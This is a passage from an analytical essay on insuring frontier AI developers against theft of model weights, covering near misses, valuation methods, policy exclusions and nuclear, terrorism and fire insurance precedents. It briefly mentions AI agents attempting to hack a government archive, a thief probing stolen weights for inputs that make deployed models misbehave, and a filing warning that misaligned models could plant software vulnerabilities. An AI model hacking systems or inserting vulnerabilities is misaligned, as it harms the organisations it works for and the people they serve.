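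They also vary in how close they came to a theft of the weights. A recorder in a conference room could capture research plans or perhaps a password, but not terabytes of weights. Someone inside the sales system might or might not be able to reach the weights.

Outsiders may also find near misses long after they happen. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, 2026) describes failed attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government archive in May and June 2026. The research group Transluce reported the attempts to the government in late September and could not confidently say whose agents were responsible. A sudden rise in reported near misses might therefore mean more attacks or just more people looking for them.

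### Tests by hired attackers

Penetration tests can show whether an intruder could go on to reach the weights, which near misses don't reveal. For example, a developer could let testers start inside its sales system and see whether they can reach the weights. Repeating this from several starting points would show which kinds of intrusion are dangerous. Trout and colleagues recommend a similar approach to insuring AI agents, treating test results as "quasi-actuarial data" when past losses are too few or too old.

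Their reason is that, by their estimate, the length of task AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. If attacking agents improve at anything like that rate, a year-old test is weak evidence of what they can do now. Cathedral's intrusion took less than 12 hours, so an attacker could repeat such attempts often.

Defenders benefit from AI too, so the rate of theft won't necessarily rise in step with AI's abilities. OpenAI said it used its own models to study the recorder and identify the employee who had planted it.

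Tests also can't show how often real attackers will try to steal the weights. If testers succeed half the time, the developer has serious weaknesses, but thefts could still be rare if few capable attackers are interested. Real attackers can also learn from the developer's defences and choose a route the testers never tried.

### Thefts of other prized secrets

Spies have targeted chip designs, weapons plans and hacking tools for much longer than model weights. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that had belonged to the US National Security Agency, which shows that even an organisation that specialises in hacking can lose its own secrets. Chip companies are also targets. A man working in Arizona pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal semiconductor designs and was sentenced to time served, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced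 after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*.

These cases make it hard to believe that the rate for frontier weights is close to zero. But they are difficult to turn into a frequency, because court records identify the thieves but not all the companies that had something similar to steal. To use invented figures, 20 known thefts in ten years would be a rate of 0.4% a year if 500 companies held comparable secrets, but 4% if only 50 did. The best-known secrets also tend to be the ones that got out, so an underwriter who works from famous examples will overestimate the rate.

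Weights are harder to copy unnoticed than most of these secrets because they are so large. But they may also be more tempting to steal, since a thief who gets chip designs still has to manufacture the chips.

How often weights are stolen also depends on the thief's alternatives. A competitor that can cheaply distill a model through ordinary customer accounts has less reason to risk stealing it. If developers stop distillation, some of those competitors may turn to theft. Thefts would then become more frequent even though the developers' storage was as secure as before, and the insurer could not have predicted the increase from the number of past thefts.

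## What a theft would cost and what policies would pay

The cost of a theft depends heavily on what the thief does with the copy. An intelligence agency might run the model in secret for years without taking any customers from the developer, whereas someone who posted the weights online would let any cloud company sell the same model. The $1 billion in the earlier illustrations was a placeholder for this range. The share of the loss an insurer would pay depends as much on the policy's wording as on the damage.

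### The parts of the loss

| Part of the loss | Can anyone measure it? | Do insurers normally cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation and rebuilding | Yes, from invoices | Mostly, under cyber policies |
| Lost exclusivity and revenue | Only against an estimate of what sales would have been | Rarely |
| Fall in the company's value | Roughly, if its shares trade publicly | No, though some policies cover investors' lawsuits |
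| Liability for harm done with the copy | Only after a judgment or settlement | Partly, with many exclusions |
| Harm that no court charges to the developer | Very roughly | No |

Investigators have to find out what the thief took and whether the thief still has access. The developer may then have to replace many of the machines that held the weights. Cyber insurers usually pay to restore systems to their former state but not to improve them, so a developer that installed hardware limits on outgoing data after a theft would probably have to pay for them itself.

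Many cyber policies also cover income lost while an attack keeps systems offline. Copying weights doesn't take systems offline, but a developer might shut down its own service to look for the intruder, and only some policies cover a voluntary shutdown. The lost income could be large. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which is more than $180 million a day. Anthropic would keep much of that income during a short outage, because subscribers pay by the month.

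Investors can estimate how much a theft reduced a listed company's value by comparing the change in its share price with the market's on the day the news breaks. If a hypothetical company worth $500 billion falls by 4% while the market rises by 1%, the theft appears to have cost its shareholders 5%, or $25 billion. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) applies for a listing on Nasdaq, so this method may soon work for Anthropic. But the fall in price reflects all the losses investors fear, including lost sales and lawsuits, so an insurer that added the $25 billion to those losses would count them twice.

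Shareholders might also sue, arguing that executives had misled them about security. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance covers such claims. Anthropic disclosed rising D&O costs in its IPO filing, according to Sellers (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

Liability to strangers is much harder to predict. Someone injured by a criminal using a stolen model would generally have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and that its carelessness caused the injury. The developer would reply that the thief and the criminal caused it. Courts are often reluctant to hold a company responsible for a stranger's crime, but less so if the crime was foreseeable, and frontier developers have warned publicly about theft and misuse for years. The victim would also need evidence that the criminal used this particular model.

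A change in the law could suddenly raise this part of the loss. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* proposes strict liability for some AI harms, under which a victim would not have to prove carelessness. If a legislature applied that rule to stolen models, the expected loss would rise even if thefts were no more common. Good security would still make a theft less likely, but a developer could no longer use it as a defence in court.

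The harm to society could exceed anything a developer could pay. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, estimated that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage and trillions in wider economic losses, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. The estimate isn't specific to stolen models. The wider losses would come from insurers withdrawing cover, businesses losing interest in AI and investors leaving the industry, and no court would make a developer pay for them. A premium for weight theft wouldn't reflect these losses, so a low premium wouldn't mean the theft posed little danger to the public.

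### Three ways to value the weights

Lost exclusivity is the part of the loss most specific to weight theft, and there are at least three ways to price it.

The simplest is what the developer spent on training. In 2024 Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. RAND's figure for Gemini Ultra, a model from December 2023, was nearly $200 million. Three more years of growth at that rate give:

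$200 million × 2.4³ ≈ $2.8 billion

This figure is an extrapolation, not a reported cost, and it leaves out most failed experiments. Training cost is easy to audit but can be a poor guide to value, since a developer could spend $2.8 billion on a disappointing model that nobody wants to steal.

Replacement cost is what someone would have to spend today to train an equally good model. It falls quickly, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, also from 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If cost falls in proportion, then after t months:

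replacement cost = training cost × 0.5^(t ÷ 8)

A model that cost $2.8 billion would cost $1.4 billion to replace after eight months and $700 million after 16. Cheaper chips would reduce these figures further. But replacement cost measures what the thief saves. It doesn't measure the developer's loss, because the developer still has the model.

Lost profit comes closest to the developer's actual loss. It is limited to the period before newer models make the stolen one obsolete, which may be short. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of matching a given level of performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. A stolen copy of the best model would soon compete with much cheaper models of the same quality. If the damage to sales shrinks steadily to zero over that period, then:

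lost profit = R × q × m × T ÷ 2

Here R is the yearly revenue from the model, q is the share of sales lost at first, m is the profit on each dollar of lost sales, and T is the number of years until the model is outdated.

The margin m should be the price minus the costs the developer avoids when it loses a sale, such as computing for that customer. Mowshowitz cites an adjusted operating margin of 11% for Anthropic's third quarter, but using that figure for m would probably understate the lost profit, because operating margin also subtracts costs such as research, which a company still has to pay when it loses a customer.

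The table gives values for a hypothetical model stolen eight months after training. It assumes that the model brings in $30 billion a year, that each dollar of lost sales would have yielded 50 cents of profit, and that the model will be outdated in six months. The premiums use the earlier illustrative figures of a 1% chance of theft and a 35% loading.

| Method | Value | Yearly premium |
|---|---|---|
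| Restoring the file, which the developer still has | $0 | $0 |
| Training cost | $2.8 billion | $43 million |
| Replacement cost | $1.4 billion | $22 million |
| Lost profit if a spy agency uses the copy secretly | $0 | $0 |
| Lost profit if a rival takes 10% of sales | $375 million | $5.8 million |
| Lost profit if the weights go online and half of sales disappear | $1.9 billion | $29 million |

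The last three rows describe the same model with the same security. An insurer that measured losses by lost profit would have to judge how likely each kind of thief is, and that judgment could change the premium more than a good security rating would.

Courts have disagreed about similar questions. American trade secret law lets an owner claim its own losses and the thief's gains, or in some cases a reasonable royalty. In *Epic Systems v. Tata* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld a $140 million award based on the research and development costs the defendant had avoided. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), another appeals court threw out an award of about $285 million for avoided costs because the owner still had its secrets and had lost only about $8.5 million in profits. That reasoning fits a stolen model that the thief keeps private better than one that anyone can download, since publication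 destroys the secret.

An insurer could avoid a dispute over the model's value by agreeing on it with the developer in advance, as insurers often do for paintings. The policy might pay $1 billion for a theft in the model's first three months and less in each later month. But if it still paid $1 billion when the developer was about to retire the model, the developer would gain from a theft and have little reason to protect the model carefully. The agreed value would therefore have to fall at least as fast as the model's real value.

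### What ordinary policies would pay

Cyber policies typically exclude the value of intellectual property, including trade secrets. The insurer pays to investigate a theft and restore damaged files, but not for what the stolen information was worth. Insurers have good reason to exclude this value, because the owner knows far more than they do about what a secret is worth and has an incentive to exaggerate after a theft. Most companies rarely face such a loss, but for a frontier developer the exclusion rules out coverage for every figure in the valuation table.

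Cyber policies usually cover some liability too, mainly for failing to protect other people's data. This cover could matter if the weights contained personal information, since models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. A developer might also hold versions of a model that it had trained further on customers' confidential documents. If those versions were stolen, the customers could sue even if the thief never used the model to hurt anyone.

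Technology errors and omissions insurance, or tech E&O, pays when a customer loses money because the policyholder's product or service failed. It might cover a claim by a customer whose customised model was stolen. It is less likely to cover a claim by a stranger injured by a criminal using a stolen model, because the stranger isn't a customer and these policies often exclude bodily injury. They often exclude some intellectual property claims too.

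General liability insurance covers bodily injury and property damage. The standard American form doesn't count electronic data as tangible property, so copying weights isn't "property damage", but an explosion or poisoning caused with stolen weights could lead to a valid claim. Since January 2026, however, insurers have been able to add optional exclusions from Verisk and its ISO unit for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI. A death caused with a stolen model could therefore go uncovered. The cyber and E&O insurers might refuse to pay because it is a bodily injury, and the general liability insurer might refuse because it involves generative AI.

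Specialist intellectual property policies come closest to covering the missing value. Many pay the legal costs of suing someone who took a secret or defending against such a claim. That helps against a rival in the same country but does little against a foreign intelligence agency. Policies that pay for the lost value of a trade secret are much rarer. To claim on one, a developer would need to show that it had identified the secret beforehand and taken reasonable steps to protect it. That is easier for weights than for most secrets, because weights are discrete files.

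### What insurers have filed about AI

RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) examined how American insurers treat AI in the policies they file with regulators. Sasha Romanosky, who led the earlier study of cyber filings, wrote it with Celine Robinson. They sorted insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that cover them explicitly and those whose policies don't mention AI, according to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*.

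The last group is the largest, though Romanosky and Robinson inferred its size by elimination. Its policies were written before generative AI was a concern, so payment is possible but disputes are more likely. For weight theft, this may suit a developer reasonably well, because the theft is a computer break-in with an unusual target. A policy that covers the investigation of a break-in should do so even if the stolen file is a model.

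An exclusion can be so broad that it removes even this. Berkley, one of the excluding insurers, filed an exclusion for specialty policies that applies to any use, development or deployment of AI, as well as staff training and public statements about AI. An insurer could argue that this includes almost everything a frontier developer does. The theft might also begin with a flaw that an AI model introduced into the company's software. In its S-1 filing, Anthropic warns that misaligned models could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Because the exclusion applies to public statements about AI, it would also remove D&O cover for shareholders' claims that the company had exaggerated its AI capabilities.

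Nobody knows how widely insurers use such exclusions. ISO's forms appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies, but Romanosky and Robinson had no data on how many insurers had adopted the optional AI exclusions. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites a report by The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests. An insurer may add an approved exclusion only to the policies of customers it considers risky, which would probably include frontier developers.

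Insurers that cover AI mostly cover losses other than stolen weights. Munich Re's cover includes models that underperform, hallucinate or infringe someone else's intellectual property. AXA XL covers poisoned training data, infringement of rights to training data, and breaches of the EU's AI Act. Coalition comes closer with a 2024 addition to its cyber policies, which confirms cover for security failures that involve AI. None of these descriptions includes the value of stolen weights.

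Past lawsuits and incidents are little help in estimating how much a theft of model weights would cost. Of the 249 generative AI lawsuits that Romanosky and Robinson examined, 150 concerned intellectual property or the way developers trained their models. An insurer can use the lawsuits to estimate what it costs a developer to be accused of taking other people's work, which is a different loss from having its own weights stolen. Of 713 public incidents, 599 concerned misinformation and deepfakes.

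### When a state is the thief

War exclusions are much older than cyber insurance, and insurers have struggled to adapt them. The best-known dispute followed NotPetya, malicious software that spread worldwide in June 2017. The American and British governments blamed Russia in February 2018. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion in losses under its property insurance, and its insurers argued that the attack was an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, finding that the exclusion for hostile or warlike action didn't apply to a cyberattack on a company outside any armed conflict.

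Newer policies address state-backed attacks directly. Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers sell cyber cover, told its members to exclude some of them from standalone cyber policies that begin or renew from 31 March 2023. At a minimum, these policies must exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security capabilities.

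The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's market, publishes model clauses for excluding state cyber operations. The strictest clause excludes all of them. The others exclude operations that take place during a war or seriously harm a country's essential services, security or defence. One of these also caps what the insurer pays for less serious operations. The 2023 versions define a cyber operation to include using a computer to copy information, so a state's quiet theft of weights would count as one.

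Under the strictest clause, the insurer would pay nothing for such a theft. Under the others, payment would depend on whether losing the weights seriously harmed the country's security. Espionage doesn't close hospitals or cut off electricity, so the developer would have a good argument that the exclusion didn't apply. But officials might well call the theft of a leading model a disaster for national security, and the insurer could cite their statements as grounds for refusing to pay.

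Under the model clauses, the insurer has to prove that a state was responsible. Some versions have both sides consider whatever objectively reasonable evidence is available, which may include an official statement by the government of the country where the affected computers are. Other versions leave out this provision, so a court or arbitrator would decide under the ordinary rules of evidence.

Governments may be slow to say who stole the weights, or may never say. A government that learned of the theft from a spy would not want to expose the spy to settle an insurance dispute. Private investigators can compare the thief's tools and methods with those from earlier attacks, but a careful thief can imitate someone else. The insurer and the developer would also want opposite conclusions about who was responsible. A developer might prefer to tell its insurer that a criminal gang stole the weights,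 even while telling the public that only a powerful state could have beaten its security.

An underwriter can include this uncertainty in the price. Let s be the share of insured losses that states cause, and a the chance that the insurer can prove it and apply the exclusion. If thefts by states and by others cost the same on average, then:

average payment = average loss within the policy's terms × (1 − s × a)

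If s were 70% and a were 50% (invented figures), the insurer would pay 65% of what it would pay without the exclusion. If it could always prove a state's involvement, it would pay 30%.

The exclusion also affects how much a higher security rating lowers the premium. Moving from SL3 to SL4 mainly protects a developer against leading state-backed groups. If the policy excludes thefts by those groups, the extra security saves the insurer little, and the developer should get only a small discount for a very expensive improvement. A developer that wants a larger discount for SL4 has to buy a policy that covers state-backed theft, which would cost more before the discount.

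### What frontier developers have bought

OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged through the insurance broker Aon. The figure comes from an October 2025 Financial Times report, but another of the newspaper's sources put it significantly lower, according to Insurance Journal (2025). All the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible cost of the multibillion-dollar legal claims OpenAI faced. The reports don't indicate whether the policies cover theft of weights. Specialist AI insurers offer much less, with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to CSIS.

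Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books shows that insurance may not cover all of a large claim. Semafor reported that some of the money would come from the company's own funds, and Sellers reports that insurance didn't fully pay for the settlement. CSIS describes the whole amount as coming from Anthropic's balance sheet.

*Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that the company said in its October 2026 filing that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents. The filing also describes weights as targets for foreign spies. Together, these disclosures are a warning to shareholders that they could bear much of the cost of a theft. According to Sellers, the filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to compensate others without limit. An underwriter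 would want to know whether any of them apply after a security breach, because insurers often exclude liability that exists only because a company agreed to it in a contract.

A hypothetical theft can illustrate how little of a loss an insurer might pay. The developer spends $40 million on investigation and $160 million on rebuilding, including $100 million on improvements. It also loses $375 million in profit to a rival and pays $500 million to settle lawsuits, bringing its total loss to $1,075 million. Its insurance has a single $300 million limit for all losses combined and, for simplicity, no retention.

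| Exclusions besides improvements and lost value | Insurer pays | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|
| None that applies | $300 million | $775 million |
| Liability involving AI | $100 million | $975 million |
| All state-backed theft, and a state did it | $0 | $1,075 million |

If every theft looked like this one and the yearly chance of theft were 1%, the premium would be about $4.6 million without further exclusions and $1.5 million with the AI exclusion. Both are far below the $15.4 million in the earlier illustration, even though the developer's loss is slightly larger. The policy costs less because it covers less, so an insurer could sell it without knowing what the weights are worth.

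A limit also partly answers a more general objection to AI insurance. Insurers often judge a risk against nine criteria proposed by the economist Baruch Berliner. According to CSIS, generative AI fails three of them outright: the maximum possible loss, the frequency of losses, and the gap between what the insurer and the customer know. The Geneva Association, a research group for the insurance industry, also stresses maximum losses and the information gap, but adds large average losses. A $300 million limit fixes the insurer's maximum loss and keeps its average payment below that amount. The insurer is still uncertain how often thefts will occur and how good the developer's security is, and the developer still bears any loss above the limit.

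Some developers could bear the smaller losses themselves. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, and the $775 million in the first row of the table is about 0.6% of that. For such a company, insurance would be most useful against very large liability claims, which are the hardest for an insurer to cover. A smaller frontier developer might also need insurance for the investigation and the first lawsuits.

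Insurance Journal reports that OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money and creating a captive, an insurance company owned by its parent. A captive can manage the money set aside and may buy further cover from outside insurers. Until it does, the parent's shareholders still bear the loss. The captive could charge its parent less for better security, but the discount would only move money within the group, and no outsider would lose money if the security rating were wrong.

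## How insurers cover other disasters with few past losses

Insurers have covered nuclear power stations since the 1950s with only one major American accident to learn from. They also cover terrorism, where an attacker chooses the target, and have scored buildings' fire protection for more than a century. In each case they found a substitute for a long record of losses.

### Nuclear inspections

Every commercial nuclear operator in the United States buys its first layer of liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) describes how the pool works, relying largely on information from ANI. The pool's underwriters can't calculate a price from past accidents, so they use judgement, comparing reactors by type, use, power, location, containment and operating history. Power and location usually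 affect the premium most, so a well-run reactor near a city can cost more to insure than a badly run one in the countryside.

Engineers from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) also inspect the sites, partly to collect information for setting prices, according to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*. Their findings go into an engineering rating factor, which can add a surcharge to the base premium. ANI described its assessments as "primarily qualitative" in *Nuclear insurance risk assessment using risk-based methodology*. ANI's approach is the closest existing model for insuring weights, because the price depends partly on what a specialist finds on site.

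Nobody has been able to check these ratings properly against losses, because only one significant nuclear event in the US, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, has led to liability claims. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that the engineering factor correlates with the government regulator's findings and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body. This is somewhat reassuring, but all three groups of inspectors may be checking for the same things and missing the same problems.

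There is better evidence that overall prices were reasonable. A 1981 study cited by Trout worked backwards from premiums and found that insurers were assuming about one serious accident in 400 reactor-years. The leading government study, which used a very detailed technical model, had estimated one in 20,000. A 1992 analysis of actual events found that the underwriters' judgement had been closer. The insurers may have been cautious rather than well informed, and the 1981 study came out after Three Mile Island, so their prices may already have reflected that accident.

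Nuclear engineers can also test pumps and valves many times and combine the failure rates, which gives them data that security specialists mostly lack. If a pump and its backup each fail once in 1,000 attempts (an invented figure) and fail independently, both will fail together once in a million. But defences against a thief don't fail at random, and one bribed administrator might be able to switch off several layers at once.

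### Pools and refunds

When the nuclear pool formed in 1956, it offered $60 million of liability cover, while no other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million. Each member takes a fixed share of the premiums and losses, and doesn't have to cover the share of a member that defaults. By 2019 the pool had 23 members, which kept 66% of the risk and passed most of the rest to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders.

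The pool stayed in business after nuclear accidents and terrorist attacks. After the Three Mile Island accident, it raised its limit from $140 million to $160 million with only a modest increase in prices. But some members left after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, and one left after the Fukushima accident in Japan, although the pool had no claims from that accident.

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) deals with uncertainty about the right price by charging more at first and refunding part of the premium later. It puts about 75% of each premium into a reserve for claims, holds the money for ten years and then returns some of it, depending on the whole industry's losses. In 2019 a site with one reactor paid an average of $987,000 for $450 million of cover. About $740,000 of that would go into the reserve. If ANI returned 92% of it, as it did with the reserve premiums from 2008, the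 operator would get back about $681,000, and its cover would have cost $306,000 plus lost interest. Refunds have sometimes been much smaller. ANI returned only 21.5% of the reserve premiums from 1989.

This arrangement would suit weight theft, because an insurer and a developer could agree on a premium without agreeing on how often thefts will occur. In the earlier illustration, ten developers paid a total of $154 million a year. If 75% of that went into a reserve, about $115 million a year, the reserve would take almost nine years to reach $1 billion, the assumed cost of one theft. If a theft occurred before then, the insurers would have to cover the shortfall. And because refunds depend on every developer's losses, they would do little to reward the developer with the best security.

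Nuclear property insurers tried another way of learning from a short record. A formula in *Nuclear Property Insurance*, written before the industry had 20 years of experience, separates ordinary losses from very large ones:

rate change = (Aₙ + Aₑ × Z + Eₑ × (1 − Z)) ÷ Eₜ

Aₙ and Aₑ are the actual loss ratios for ordinary and very large losses, Eₑ is the expected ratio for very large losses, and Eₜ is the expected ratio for all losses. Z is the credibility given to the record of very large losses. Ordinary losses get full credibility.

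As an invented example, suppose an insurer expects a total loss ratio of 60%, of which 40 points are for very large losses. Ordinary losses turn out to be 15%, no large losses occur, and Z, the credibility given to the record of large losses, is 0.1. The new rate is (0.15 + 0 + 0.40 × 0.9) ÷ 0.60, or 85% of the old one. If the insurer had given that record full credibility, the rate would have fallen by three-quarters. An insurer of model weights could likewise adjust its price quickly for the cost of investigating minor break-ins but change its estimate for thefts only slowly.

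### Sharing the largest losses

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits how much the nuclear industry has to pay after an accident and spreads the cost over several layers. The table gives recent figures from *Nuclear Insurance*, a fact sheet from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | ANI, under the site's policy | $500 million |
| Second | Every reactor operator, after the accident | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
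| Above both | Congress decides | Not fixed |

Private insurers therefore carry only about 3% of the first two layers combined. The second layer costs operators very little until there is an accident, but then all of them have to pay, however safe their own reactors are. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the yearly maximum at $24.7 million per reactor, so collecting $158 million from each would take more than six years. The Act doesn't specify where money for the top layer would come from.

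Critics of the Act call it an unjustified subsidy, while supporters argue that without it victims might wait longer for compensation or never receive it (Congressional Research Service, 2018). The Act also simplifies claims. The operator's policy covers anyone who contributed to an accident, and victims of a severe accident don't have to prove that the operator was at fault.

In a second layer like this, the number of contributors matters more than how well anyone assesses the risk. A similar layer for ten frontier developers would need $1.5 billion from each to reach $15 billion. Anthropic could pay that from its current cash, but a smaller developer might not survive it.

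Decades of experience haven't made private insurers willing to cover much larger nuclear losses either. Adjusted for inflation, the $60 million they offered in 1957 was worth more than the $450 million they offered in 2019. ANI's policies cover terrorist attacks on reactors, but only because the federal government reinsures that coverage. Without that support, ANI would probably replace the separate limits for each site with a single limit for the whole industry.

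### Terrorism

Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, even though earlier attacks had caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars. The attacks of 11 September cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many responded by excluding terrorism or raising prices steeply. Chicago's O'Hare airport had been paying about $125,000 a year for $750 million of cover. Afterwards it could get only $150 million, for $6.9 million a year. According to Trout, the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

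Modelling firms then tried to supply the missing estimates. They listed possible targets and kinds of attack, and asked people with experience in intelligence and counterterrorism how likely each combination was. Engineers estimated the damage, for example by simulating how a bomb of a given size would affect nearby buildings. Multiplying each attack's probability by its damage and adding the results gives an expected loss.

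Insurers can test the engineering behind a terrorism model's estimates of blast damage, but there have been too few large attacks to test its probabilities. Underwriters have told Trout that they find the models very uncertain but better than nothing. He found evidence that prices vary at least by sector, which is much less precise than pricing each building according to its security. A model of weight theft would also have too few past events to test its probabilities, and it would have no equivalent of blast physics for estimating the damage.

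Some terrorism models also use game theory, because an attacker who finds one target well protected may choose another. This affects how large a discount for better security should be. Suppose ten developers each face one serious attempt a year, with a 1% chance of success (invented figures). An insurer covering all ten should expect 0.1 thefts a year. If one developer halves the chance that an attempt on it succeeds and the attackers don't react, the total falls to 0.095. If its attacker goes after a competitor instead, the total stays at 0.1. The careful developer is much safer, but the insurer has saved nothing, so it can't fund a discount without charging the others more.

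Congress brought terrorism cover back with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Insurers have to offer the cover, and the government pays part of the largest losses. Under the current rules, an insurer first pays losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines, and the government pays 80% of the rest. For example, an insurer with $1 billion in those premiums and $1 billion in losses would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $800 million, for a total of $360 million. The government would pay the other $640 million.

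The government doesn't charge insurers for this protection in advance. After an attack, it can recover money through a surcharge on commercial policies, but the surcharge is the same percentage for every company, regardless of its security. Insurers can still offer discounts for good security on the part of the loss they cover themselves, but the more of the loss the government covers for free, the less reason they have to assess each company's security.

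The programme would be unlikely to help after a theft of weights. The Treasury has to certify an attack as terrorism, and the act must be violent or dangerous and intended to coerce civilians or influence the government. A spy who secretly copies the weights is trying to avoid any such effect.

### Fire

Fire insurers of the late nineteenth century knew that brick burned less readily than wood, but had few reliable statistics on how much such differences affected losses. They wrote schedules that began with a rate for a standard building in a standard city and added charges for faults such as an unprotected stairwell. Insurers also helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, as Trout and colleagues recount, and fire underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. Local governments adopt the safety codes that such organisations write,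 and insurers reinforce the codes by adjusting prices according to how strictly each community enforces them, CSIS reports.

A modern example is ISO's Fire Suppression Rating Schedule, which scores communities' fire protection. It gives up to 50 points for the fire department, 40 for the water supply and 10 for handling emergency calls, with a few more available for prevention. The total determines a class from 1 to 10, which many insurers use when setting prices. The schedule also deducts points when the fire department and water supply are badly mismatched, because even a superb fire department can do little without water. RAND refuses to average security scores for much the same reason.

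Fire insurance is the best of the three precedents for pricing from an engineering score, because fires are common enough that insurers could check the scores against claims from huge numbers of buildings and correct the scores. An insurer could easily write a similar scoring schedule for model weights, with points for limiting outgoing data or keeping fewer copies, but it would have no claims to show whether 10 points should lower the price by 2% or by half.

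Accidental fires also don't involve an attacker who studies a building's defences. But fires can spread, and the Chicago fire of 1871 bankrupted dozens of insurers that had sold too many policies in one city.

### How much cover the market could supply

Trout asked insurers how they would respond if the law required frontier developers to carry cover for catastrophic harm to others. A few might offer up to several hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly price of about 6% to 10% of the limit, which the table compares with other prices. He expects the market to fail at some point well above $500 million.

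| Cover | Yearly premium as a share of the limit |
|---|---|
| O'Hare airport, terrorism, before September 2001 | 0.02% |
| Cyber, typical range | 0.05% to 0.5% |
| Nuclear liability, one-reactor site, 2019 | 0.22% |
| O'Hare airport, terrorism, after September 2001 | 4.6% |
| Catastrophic liability for a frontier developer | 6% to 10% |

A $300 million policy at these rates would cost a developer $18 million to $30 million a year. If 35% of the premium is loading, the rest would pay for one loss of the full limit every 15 to 26 years. The quotes show that insurers would charge a lot for uncertainty, but they were informal and covered all kinds of AI catastrophe, so they aren't estimates of how often thieves will steal weights.

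Even $500 million is small compared with the possible losses. It is about a quarter of the $1.9 billion in lost profit from the earlier example of weights posted online, and 2% of the $25 billion fall in a hypothetical developer's value. For a disaster with $100 billion in direct damage, it is 0.5%.

Trout and colleagues are more optimistic about the market as a whole. They think private insurers could absorb an AI catastrophe costing tens of billions of dollars, though it would strain them, and that companies using AI agents could have billions of dollars in cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate. These estimates are consistent with the $500 million figure because insurers can pay far more across thousands of policies than they are willing to risk on one developer.

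### When one flaw exposes several developers

Frontier developers share many suppliers, including cloud companies, chip makers and vendors of ordinary office software. A flaw in one supplier's product could let a thief into several developers' systems at once. This accumulation of risk doesn't necessarily change the expected loss, but it can greatly increase the premium.

The ten developers from before each have a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion theft. If the thefts are independent, an insurer that wants to survive all but the worst year in 250 needs $2 billion, enough to cover two thefts. If half of each developer's risk instead comes from one shared flaw, which has a 0.5% chance each year of exposing all ten, the expected loss is still about $100 million a year, but the insurer needs $10 billion.

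If investors want a 10% yearly return on that money (another invented figure), the cost of capital rises from $200 million to $1 billion a year. The average premium, including the expected loss, would rise from about $30 million to $110 million per developer before expenses. An underwriter could reduce this by limiting how much it pays for any single cause.

The same theft could lead to claims from the developer's customers. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. A thief with the weights of one of these models could search privately for inputs that make it misbehave, then use those inputs against thousands of businesses. An insurer that covered both the developer and those businesses would lose money on all of them. CSIS considers this concentration closer to terrorism or pandemic risk than to ordinary liability.

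### A mutual, compulsory cover and a public backstop

Trout has made the most detailed proposals for overcoming these limits. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends making frontier developers liable for catastrophic AI incidents even if they weren't careless, capping that liability and requiring them to insure it. Trout was an independent researcher at the time and now works for AIUC, which could gain from compulsory AI insurance, though he states that the company didn't fund his 2025 paper.

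He argues mainly that developers don't face the full cost of a disaster, because a company can't pay more than it owns. He also thinks the developers who most underestimate the risks will tend to move fastest and win the market. A premium would make developers pay every year for a cost that is otherwise distant and disputed.

In the 2025 paper, Trout warns against a broad insurance requirement with a limit of about $100 million, because insurers would exclude the worst risks and do little to prevent them. He would instead require a few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. They couldn't insure themselves through a captive, which would have little reason to challenge its parent company. He doesn't expect the ordinary market to supply that much cover, so he wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual. If they refused, the government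 could make insurers form a pool.

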